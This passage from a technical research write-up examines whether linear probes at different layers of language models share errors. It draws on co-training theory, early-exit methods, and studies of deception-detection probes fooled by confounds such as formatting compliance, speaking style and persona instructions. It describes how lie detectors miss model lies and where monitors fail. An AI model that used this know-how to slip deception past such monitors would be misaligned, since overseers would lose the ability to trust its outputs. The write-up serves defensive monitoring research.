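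Even for the whole sequence, the inequality limits only the information available to the probes. Each probe may use only part of that information, so the inequality does not show that they make the same errors. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the sign of each matches the label in 90% of texts, with independent errors. If one probe reads only the first coordinate and another reads only the second, their errors are independent even though both use the same state. When 1% of texts are harmful, a text flagged by both probes is harmful 45% of the time, compared with 8% when only one probe is used.

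But a linear probe trained on both coordinates would weight them equally, and its score would be highest when both were positive. That score would already reflect the agreement between the two narrower probes. If a second probe, at the next layer, also read both coordinates, its flag would add nothing. Agreement between layers provides extra evidence only if each probe has missed something that the other uses, for instance because it was trained on too few labels or the information was at another token.

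### A confound that every probe reads

Suppose every probe has learned to flag texts that contain the word "kill" and responds to nothing else. If 5% of harmless texts contain the word, the false-positive rate for unanimous flags is 5%, whether two layers are probed or 12.

Probes usually respond to other things as well. Let c be the share of harmless texts that contain the confound, and suppose that each probe also flags a share e of the remaining harmless texts, with independent errors. The share of harmless texts that all n probes flag is

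c + (1 − c) · eⁿ

The second term quickly approaches zero as n grows, but c remains. The next table uses c = 0.05 and e = 0.053, so each probe has the same 10% false-positive rate as before. It also assumes that each probe catches 90% of harmful texts, that the probes' misses are independent, and that 1% of texts are harmful. The last two columns show the share of unanimous flags that are correct.

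| Number of probes | Harmful texts that all flag | Harmless texts that all flag | With the shared confound | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 73% | 5% | 13% | 88% |
| 6 | 53% | 5% | 10% | over 99% |
| 12 | 28% | 5% | 5% | over 99% |

With the confound, a unanimous flag from 12 probes is weaker evidence than a flag from one probe. The additional probes no longer remove false positives, but each misses some harmful texts, which then don't get a unanimous flag. Even if all 12 probes flagged every harmful text, only 17% of unanimous flags would be correct.

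Probes fitted separately at each layer can still share errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit the linear probe at each of their six layers independently, but all six learn from the same transcripts and labels. If an irrelevant property predicts the label in such data and is linearly decodable at every layer, each probe can learn to use it. Systematic labelling errors have the same effect. If annotators marked every mention of drugs as harmful, probes at all layers would learn to flag medical questions that mention drugs. Researchers can use specially designed test texts to look for shared confounds (see "Tests for confounds that all layers share").

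### What conditional independence makes possible

Co-training theory shows how valuable conditional independence is when it holds. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples with two different descriptions, which they called views. Their main case was classifying university web pages. One view was the words on a page, and the other was the words in links pointing to it from other pages. They assumed that either view alone would be enough to classify the page correctly.

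They proved that, if the views are conditionally independent given the label, a weak classifier on one view is enough to train an accurate classifier on the other without any further labels. The weak classifier labels many pages, and the second classifier learns from those labels. Many of the labels are wrong, but the errors are independent of the words in the links, given the true label. They therefore act as random noise, which a suitable learning method can overcome with enough examples.

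For example, suppose 22% of pages are course home pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, half of them course pages. Using this word as the label misses 77% of course pages and wrongly marks 6% of the others. The proof requires only that these two error rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.84.

If the errors are related to the second view, the method can fail. Suppose the other pages with "handouts" are mostly conference pages, and links to them often contain the word "workshop". The second classifier would then learn to treat "workshop" as a sign of a course page. Blum and Mitchell point out that in the extreme case, where the two views are identical, unlabelled examples may provide no useful information.

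They tested co-training on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. Two classifiers started with 12 labelled pages and repeatedly added the pages they were most confident about to the shared training set. The table gives percentage error rates averaged over five random splits of the data. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error of 22%.

| | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
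|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| With co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Co-training roughly halved the error of the page classifier and the combined classifier, but Blum and Mitchell caution that they tested only one dataset and one category. They also doubt that their independence assumption is realistic. Under that assumption, unlabelled pages alone would almost determine which pages belong together, and a slight hint would then be enough to identify the course pages.

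*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proved that the rate of agreement between two classifiers can bound their error rates. The reasoning also uses the data-processing inequality. If the classifiers' views are independent given the label, any information their verdicts share must come from the label. So if two classifiers agree often, and neither gives the same answer for every input, their verdicts must follow the label closely.

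Their bound has a simple form if neither classifier abstains and the sample is very large. Let d be the share of texts that classifier A labels differently, among those to which classifier B gives a particular label. If d is below one half for every label, then A's error rate on texts with that label is at most

d / (1 − 2d)

This holds unless the two labels are swapped, which a few labelled examples can rule out. Suppose harmful and harmless texts are equally common, and two probes are each right 90% of the time with independent errors. Then d is 0.18, and the bound is 0.18 / 0.64, or 28%. The actual error rate is 10%, so the bound is valid but loose. When only 1% of texts are harmful, the two probes disagree on 83% of the texts that B flags, and the bound does not apply.

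Two copies of the same probe never disagree, so the formula would give an error rate of zero, although the real rate is still 10%. Probes at neighbouring layers may be nearly as similar, so their agreement cannot be used to estimate their accuracy without labels. Dasgupta and colleagues say the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice, and suggest replacing it with a limit on how much information the views share once the label is known.

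Later theory has relaxed the assumptions. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) covers views that are not sufficient on their own, and finds that co-training can still help if they provide sufficiently diverse information. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends Blum and Mitchell's result to views that depend on each other. The views must still differ somewhat, and layers differ less than a web page and the links to it, which usually have different authors, because every layer's states come from the same text and model.

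### Early exit when layers agree

Engineers have used agreement between layers to save computation since at least 2020. In early exit, a model has a classifier after every layer and stops once the answer seems settled by some criterion. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed stopping when the predicted class has stayed the same for a set number of layers, which they called the patience. With a patience of 6, seven classifiers in a row must give the same answer. If this never happens, the model uses the last classifier's answer.

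They tested the method on BERT-base and on ALBERT, a related model whose layers share the same weights. ALBERT-base has 12 layers and 12 million parameters. Unlike probes, these classifiers are trained together with the model. The table compares early exit with the full model. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it judges whether a film review is positive.

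| Model and task | Speed-up | Full model | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, average of eight tasks | 1.57 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| ALBERT-large, MNLI | 2.42 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 1.62 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 1.62 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

Early exit sped up both ALBERT and BERT, but it slightly raised ALBERT's accuracy and slightly lowered BERT's. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's intermediate layers are less suited to classification because they were never connected to an output layer during pretraining.

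They also give a mathematical condition under which early exit improves accuracy. In a 12-layer model whose intermediate classifiers have an error rate of 20% and whose last classifier has an error rate of 10%, a patience of 4 is enough to meet the condition. The proof multiplies the error rates of successive classifiers, which treats their errors as independent, although the theorem does not list independence among its assumptions. Under this calculation, the probability that five given classifiers in a row are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five made identical errors, the probability would be 20%.

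Zhou and colleagues' simulation also treats the errors as independent. Its best patience was about 3, while the real ALBERT did best with 6 or 7. They attribute the difference to real classifiers becoming more accurate with depth. Correlated errors could also contribute, because they make a short run of matching answers weaker evidence.

The speed-up suggests that the classifiers' errors were correlated. Suppose 12 classifiers on a two-class task were each right on 90% of texts and erred independently. The first seven would agree on only 48% of texts, and the average text would need about 9.1 layers, a speed-up of 1.3. The measured speed-up of 1.57 corresponds to about 7.6 layers, even though the full model was less than 90% accurate on several tasks. The comparison is rough because 1.57 is an average over different kinds of tasks.

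There is also some evidence that the errors differed. Zhou and colleagues attacked the models with TextFooler, a program that replaces words until a classifier gives the wrong answer. On SNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced the accuracy of plain ALBERT from 89.6% to 5.5%, and that of ALBERT with early exit from 89.9% to 19.3%. Requiring agreement made the attack harder, but the attack still succeeded on most texts, so changes that fooled one classifier often also fooled the others.

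A newer method takes account of how confident and how accurate each classifier is. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *BEEM*, add up the classifiers' confidences for as long as neighbouring layers agree:

S(i) = S(i − 1) + w(i) · C(i) if layers i − 1 and i predict the same class, and S(i) = w(i) · C(i) if they do not

C(i) is the probability that classifier i gives to its chosen class, and w(i) is the classifier's weight, such as its accuracy on validation data. The model stops when S(i) reaches a threshold. With accuracy-based weights, this method improved ALBERT-base by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points on the development sets of five tasks and made it 1.89 to 2.09 times as fast. On the test sets, scores improved on four tasks and fell by 0.3 points on MNLI.

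When Bajpai and Hanawal reran the patience method, it scored 0.1 to 0.7 points below plain ALBERT on all five development sets. Their version ran faster than the original on every task, so it may have used a lower patience. Still, the accuracy gain Zhou and colleagues reported seems to depend on the settings.

Adding confidences can also count the same evidence repeatedly. If every classifier has a weight of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6, each agreeing layer adds 0.48, and the total passes a threshold of 1.5 at the fourth layer, even if the four classifiers are copies of one another. Bajpai and Hanawal partly avoid this problem by using labelled validation data to choose thresholds at which the early answers are wrong less often than the final layer's. They measure the combined error directly, so they do not need to assume independence at that step.

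*SQUAD* (2026) combines votes from several networks and applies a t-test to the confidences of those that agree. It stops when a lower bound on their average confidence is high enough. The bound rises as the voters' confidences become more similar. Four copies of one classifier would have identical confidences, so the bound would equal their average, as if there were no uncertainty. Layers of one network are more likely to behave like copies than separate networks are.

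Correlated errors are less of a problem for early exit than for a monitor. Early exit aims to skip layers that would not change the answer, and if neighbouring classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the later ones can often be skipped. *LEAP* (2026) compares hidden states rather than predictions. From layer 6 of a 12-layer model, it stops when the average hidden state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with that of the previous layer. An operator can infer from this that more layers would probably change little, but a hidden state that has stopped changing can still produce a wrong answer.

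### Measuring the correlation between layers

A brief search found no published measurement of error correlations between probes at different layers of a language model. The closest evidence comes from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Early Exiting with Ensemble Internal Classifiers*. They treat the classifiers as an ensemble and calculate how much information their predictions jointly provide about the label. For two classifiers with the predictions X₁ and X₂, their formula becomes

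I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Y)

The third term subtracts the information the predictions share. The last term corrects for dependence that remains once the label is known, and is zero under conditional independence. For a balanced two-class task, a classifier that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits about the label. Two copies of it still provide 0.53 bits, while two such classifiers with independent errors provide 0.74 bits.

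Sun and colleagues found that adjacent layers made the most similar predictions on MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. They did not publish a correlation coefficient, and some of the similarity may come from layers giving the same correct answers rather than making the same errors.

They then added a term to the training loss that penalises each classifier for resembling the most similar earlier one. With the patience rule, this raised ALBERT-base's average over five tasks from 82.8 to 83.5 on the development sets and from 77.1 to 77.5 on the test sets. The gain suggests that redundancy between layers was limiting accuracy, though the term also discourages overconfident predictions, which might explain part of it. Probes on a frozen model may benefit less, because training them cannot make the hidden states differ more between layers.

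Sun and colleagues also considered an ideal system that always stops at the first classifier to give the right answer. It was more accurate than the full model, so earlier layers must have correctly classified some texts that the last layer got wrong. No real system could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

An operator can measure the correlation on labelled texts from outside the training set, separately for harmful and harmless ones. For unanimous flags, a simpler test is to count the harmless texts that all the probes flag. If three probes each flag 10% of harmless texts, independent errors would produce about one unanimous flag per 1,000. The shared confound in the earlier example would produce about 50, and a fairly small test set would reveal that difference. The harmless texts have to resemble those the monitor will process, since a confound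 that is rare in the test set may be common in use.

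## Tests for confounds that all layers share

Researchers can check whether probes at all layers share a confound by testing them on data in which the confound no longer correlates with the label. Most such studies concern lies and deception, and most use models with 7 billion parameters or more. The main smaller model studied is Gemma 3 1B.

### Null probes and correction for many layers

Yen had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies into single claims, as fact-checking software does before checking them. Each biography contained an altered year, and the instruction allowed the model to correct mistakes from its own knowledge. The model often restored the original year, so the claim contradicted the biography. The aim was to test whether the hidden states at the end of a claim encode this conflict.

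The probes, one for each layer from 8 to 28, were trained on NQ-Swap, a separate collection of questions in which some of the passages contradict the known answer. Yen applied them to the claims without retraining. At layer 28, the probe separated claims that contradicted the biography from claims that agreed with it with an AUROC of 0.94. In a closer comparison, between claims with the original year and claims with the altered year, its AUROC was 0.98.

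Yen judged these scores against null probes, which show what AUROC arises without any learned signal. The main kind was a random direction in hidden-state space. In the closer comparison at layer 28, the middle 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. A direction scoring 0.09 separates the claims as well as one scoring 0.91, because reversing it turns one score into the other.

Random directions can separate two groups of states well if the groups lie far apart. Suppose one group clusters around (5, 0) and the other around (−5, 0), each with a spread of about 1. A direction at 45 degrees to the first axis still separates them almost perfectly, and only directions nearly perpendicular to that axis fail. Yen suggests that a few high-variance directions have this effect on the claims, but did not test this.

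Because there were 21 layers, Yen applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. At layer 18, the p-value for claims that contradict the biography rose from 0.046 to 0.93. Only layer 28 passed, and only under two of the three ways of drawing random directions. The table gives layer 28's corrected p-values.

| Random directions | Corrected p-value, contradicting or agreeing | Corrected p-value, original or altered year |
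|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every direction | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Spread like the training states | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Spread like the states of the claims | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Directions of the last kind tend to follow whatever varies most among the claims, so they are the hardest to outperform. Probes trained on shuffled labels were another kind of null probe, but the corrected test used only 100 per layer. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/101, or about 0.21 after correction, so no layer could have passed.

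Before running the null probes, Yen decided that the real probes had to beat them at half or more of the layers. Even without correction, the real probes beat the random directions at at most two of the 21 layers. High scores at many layers were therefore weak evidence that the probes had found a conflict.

Two common rules for choosing a layer did not help. One is to use the layer with the best held-out accuracy on the training task, and the other is to use the layer where the two classes differ most relative to the variation within each class. Both led to layer 20, where the AUROC for distinguishing original from altered years was 0.63. The AUROC was 0.91 at layer 19 and 0.60 at layer 18, so adjacent layers gave very different results on the new data.

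### A confound that probes can read at every layer

One version of the biographies had the altered year, and the other used vague wording with many pronouns and came with a different instruction. Yen fitted probes to tell which version a claim came from, using only claims that agreed with their biography. These probes had an AUROC of 1.00 at every layer from 8 to 28.

If all the false claims in a training set came from one version, the version would be a confound shared by all layers. The experiment shows that this confound is available at every layer, but it doesn't show that probes would rely on it if they could also detect the conflict itself.

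The probes trained on NQ-Swap were much less consistent across layers. Their AUROC for telling the two versions apart ranged from 0.17 at layer 12 to 0.86 at layer 19, so some layers ranked the versions in opposite orders. NQ-Swap does not contain these versions, so the probes could not have learned from its labels to tell them apart. Layers may therefore be more likely to share a confound that was in the probes' training data than one that first appears when the probes are used.

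Probes can detect some confounds only at later layers. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used probes at 41 layers to identify whether a model was doing deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. Further tests showed that task format entirely explained the separation between the three types of reasoning.

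A comparison with shuffled labels had not revealed this problem, giving a p-value below 0.0002 because the three groups of hidden states did differ. Null probes can show that a score is higher than chance would produce, but they can't show which property produced it. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks have the same limitation, since they measure how much a probe can memorise.

Researchers can test for suspected confounds directly. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, to detect whether a model was being tested or used. It compared selected probes with random directions and with classifiers given only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

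Testing on new data can also expose a confound that nobody suspected. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes for language learners' proficiency, fitted at every fifth layer. The probes lost accuracy on texts from new collections, and the researchers think the probes had partly learned to detect language and topic. Differences between sources in safety data cause the same problem, as the tests on unfamiliar datasets showed.

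### Setting truth against other properties

A probe's accuracy on new data can fall for many reasons. A more specific test for a suspected confound reverses its correlation with the label. A probe that relies entirely on the confound then ranks the examples backwards and has an AUROC of 0, compared with 0.5 for chance.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets of this kind. They tested them mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far above the small range.

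- In the likelihood dataset, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which false answers earn points and most of the answers are false. In the next round, the false answer is more likely than the true one.
- In the persona-belief dataset, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 times 6 is 13. The instructions leave the model free to agree or disagree.
- In the compliance dataset, the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false answer follows it.

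In one compliance item, the task is to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]". A probe for truth should score "(13)" higher, while a probe that detects obedience to instructions will score "[11]" higher.

The researchers tested eight earlier linear probes, which differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

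| Probe | Training contrast | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | true or false statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Zou RepE | instructed to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | instructed to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | characters who are honest or deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
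| Cooney Did-You-Lie | answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | true or false replies to the same prompt | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Every probe fails at least one test. Seven of the eight probes score below 0.5 on the compliance test, where the DolusChat probe gives the true answer the better score in only 3% of pairs. The Self-Description probe passes the compliance test but ranks every pair in the persona-belief test in the wrong order.

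von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on true and false statements, some of them negated, and added questions with a misleading instruction. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true but disobedient. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three datasets.

The researchers say this is unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounds. The result still involves some transfer, since the training instructions are about the answer's content and the compliance test is about brackets.

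A separate test gives stronger support. The model had answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. The researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character, so that probes could not infer the label from the instruction. The new probe scored 0.976 and the best earlier probe scored 0.901. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.901 when each answer followed its own instruction, but only 0.328 when both followed the same one.

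Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three confound datasets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

For the main results, each probe used a single layer between 18 and 36. The usual rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, this rule gave layers 4 and 5, so the researchers used later layers instead. The training classes of the RepE probe differ only in the instruction, so a very early layer may already separate them. For these two probes, the table shows results for both the layer given by the rule and the later layer.

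| Probe | Layer | Each answer after its own instruction | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 4 | 0.645 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| RepE | 22 | 0.862 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-Description | 5 | 0.470 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-Description | 36 | 0.196 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The early layers lack the strong reactions to compliance, but they would be of little use as a second check because they also barely detect truth. For the other six probes, the results show that a confound made the probe fail at one chosen layer. They do not show whether a probe trained on the same data would fail at other layers.

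### Changes of style and changes of layer

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four sizes of Gemma 3. In the training data, the system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Kumar trained a probe at every layer and took the best one, then tested it on prompts that also asked for a style, such as pirate speech or slang.

| Model | Original style | Average of eight other styles |
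|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model carries it out. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have answered correctly despite the instruction. On the 4B and 27B models, the probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated real lies. The probe may be useful for finding models that operate under such instructions, but the near-perfect scores in the first column do not show that it detects false answers.

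To make the probes more robust, Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data for the 4B and 27B models and tested on the other four. AUROC on the unseen styles rose to about 0.98. Kumar treats this as proof that narrow training data caused the collapse. But the probe trained only on the original style also did far better in this experiment than in the first.

| Training data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
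|---|---|---|
| Original style, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Original style, second experiment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Original style plus four others | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All the figures are averages over the same four unseen styles. Varied training data therefore account for a gain of 0.06, less than half of the recovery on the 27B model. Kumar attributes the rest to the layer, since the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34.

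If that is correct, a change of style that made one layer useless left another only slightly weaker. The 4B model gives reason to doubt this, because its score also rose, from 0.78 to 0.92, and the paper mentions no change of layer for it. Some other difference between the experiments may have raised both scores.

Kumar also examined whether a poor choice of layer explains why probes fail on a new kind of deception. This layer-mismatch test used the factual questions, a set of role-play scenarios, and examples from the MASK benchmark in which a model contradicts its own belief. Each probe learned from one dataset, which is the source, and faced another, which is the target. The test had three steps:

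- Apply the probe at the layer that works best for the source.
- Apply the same weights at the layer that works best for the target.
- Fit a new probe on the source data at the target's best layer.

| Average AUROC on the target | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Source's best layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
| Same weights at the target's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| New probe at the target's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

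Moving the probe weights to another layer lowered the score, which is expected if the useful direction differs between layers. Fitting a new probe recovered only part of the drop. Probes trained on the same source data therefore did poorly at both layers, although probes trained on the target data were nearly perfect. For one pair of datasets on the 27B model, the scores at both layers were below chance (0.402 and 0.298).

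This suggests that what the probes learned depended more on the training data than on the layer. The exact sizes are uncertain because another table in the same paper gives results for the first step that average only 0.575 and 0.418. The test also covered only two layers for each pair of datasets and none of the small models.

### Training prompts and layers compared

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the layer matters compared with the training data. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether a true statement followed a system prompt asking for honesty or one asking for deception. The team varied the prompt wording, the set of statements, the tokens and the layer.

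They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explains. Suppose one pair of prompts gives probes that score 0.60 at one layer and 0.62 at another, and a second pair gives 0.80 and 0.82 at the same layers. The choice of prompts explains 99% of the variance among these four scores, and the layer explains 1%.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
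| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On one part of MASK, a probe trained with the standard prompts scored 0.374, while one trained with prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers picked the better prompts after seeing results on this dataset, so 0.697 is optimistic.

The small effect of the layer is consistent with the idea that probes trained on the same data learn the same thing at different layers. However, the team tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Two probes can also have the same AUROC but make different mistakes, as in the constructed example with eight texts, so we cannot tell from the variance in scores whether the probes make the same mistakes.

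Results at two depths of one model are mixed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained logistic regression probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1 and tested them on four kinds of lies from a public benchmark.

| Type of lie | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the model itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
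| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the last row, one probe ranks the lie as more honest than the truthful answer in 86% of pairs and the other does so in 87%, so both must misorder at least 73% of the same pairs. At the default threshold, each probe caught at most about 1% of these lies. An operator who treated agreement between the two depths as confirmation would have accepted almost all of them as honest.

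Four other types of probe also scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on these lies at both depths. Probes trained on such lies reached 0.94 and 0.95, so a lack of information did not cause the low scores. However, the task was somewhat easier for these probes because they used hidden states from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive.

But the probes at the two depths do not always fail together. On questions about hazardous topics, the probe at 20% depth did better than chance and the one at 66% did worse than chance. Probes trained on the same data can therefore both fail on one kind of lie but give opposite results on another.

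### Probes that beat text-only baselines

Some probes are more robust than classifiers that see only the words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world.

The test for reliance on wording used 220 misleading requests. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live stock figures, but the answer is in the request. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the property that each request was designed to disguise. The probe results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

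| Classifier | Outside information | Processing | Changes something | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 61.8 |
| Words and short character strings | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 62.3 |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 62.3 |
| Probes on hidden states | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 79.1 |

The comparison with sentence embeddings is especially useful because the embeddings come from another neural network and represent more than individual words. The probes' advantage of about 17 percentage points is good evidence that they use more than surface cues.

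The misleading wording still affected the probes. The Llama probes predicted all three properties correctly for 94.0% of ordinary requests but only 60.5% of misleading ones, while the text-only classifiers fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. Choo and colleagues chose one layer for each property, so their results do not show whether the same requests would have misled probes at other layers.

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used probes to predict when an irrelevant detail will influence the model itself. In one physics problem, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct kinetic energy, 36 joules. When the area was increased to 80 m², the model gave the same answer, but with a probability lower by a factor of about 2.8.

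The team wrote 155 groups of four such problems, using algebra software to prove that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They labelled a group as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Half of the 140 groups labelled for Qwen were sensitive. The team trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state at the end of the problem and tested it on groups held out from training.

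| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Spread of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Words of the problem | 0.651 |
| Probe on the embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe clearly predicts better than the words do, but the model's own output gives almost the same information as the probe. The 95% interval for the difference between the first two rows runs from −0.074 to 0.141. The score of 0.760 is also the highest from a sweep of 28 layers, with no correction for choosing the best one.

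The probe may succeed partly by recognising the type of problem. It was most confidently wrong on problems that resembled sensitive ones but lacked the usual trigger, a distracting number close to the answer. When Mishra and colleagues left whole areas of physics out of training, the AUROC was 0.750, which was not significantly better than the scores from shuffled labels (p = 0.368). The result therefore gives more support to using hidden states over words on familiar types of problem than to the claim that the probe resists confounds.

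### Which layers each study tested

Most of the studies with the clearest confounds tested only one or two layers.

| Study | Layers tested | Result across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Yen | all from 8 to 28 | fitted probes detect the text version perfectly at every layer |
| *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* | 41 | format is detectable only after the early layers |
| *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* | every fifth | accuracy falls on new collections |
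| von Klinski and colleagues | one per probe, two for two probes | early layers lack the strong reaction to compliance |
| Kumar | all on the original data, one or two in the other tests | poor transfer at both layers, unclear result for style |
| Natarajan and colleagues | three on Gemma 2 9B | small effect on AUROC |
| Moustafa and colleagues | two | shared failure on one type of lie, opposite results on another |
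| Choo and colleagues | one per property | no comparison |
| Mishra and colleagues | all 28 | best result at layer 18 |

The studies that probed many layers did not use test data in which the label conflicts with a confound from the probe's training data. The study that built such data mostly used one layer per probe. Combining the two designs would not be difficult, particularly on a small model.

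### A test that compares errors item by item

A suitable experiment could use the compliance items and all 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B. In the training data, true answers would follow the formatting rule and false answers would break it. The test data would also include true answers that break the rule and false answers that follow it. Researchers would fit one probe per layer and record which items each probe gets wrong.

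The test set needs both kinds of items because a correlation requires some variation. If two probes get every reversed item wrong, their errors on those items are identical, but the correlation is undefined. Suppose instead that the test includes 200 true answers:

| True answers | Number | Errors by each probe | Errors shared if independent within the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
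| Break the rule | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Both kinds | 200 | 95 | 81.25 |

Each probe has an error rate of 0.475 on true answers, and both are wrong on 0.406 of them. The correlation between their errors is therefore (0.406 − 0.475²) / (0.475 × 0.525), or 0.72. All of this correlation comes from the confound, because the errors within each row are independent. Comparing the correlation across all true answers with the correlation within each row would therefore show how much of the shared error this confound explains. The same calculation is needed for false answers.

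If the overall correlation is much lower for distant layers, combining probes from those layers could help, but only if each probe detects truth. A random direction can have errors that are almost unrelated to those of a good probe, and so might a probe at a very early layer. Researchers would therefore need to compare every layer with null probes, and fit a second set of probes on data without the confound, to find out at which layers a linear probe can detect truth.
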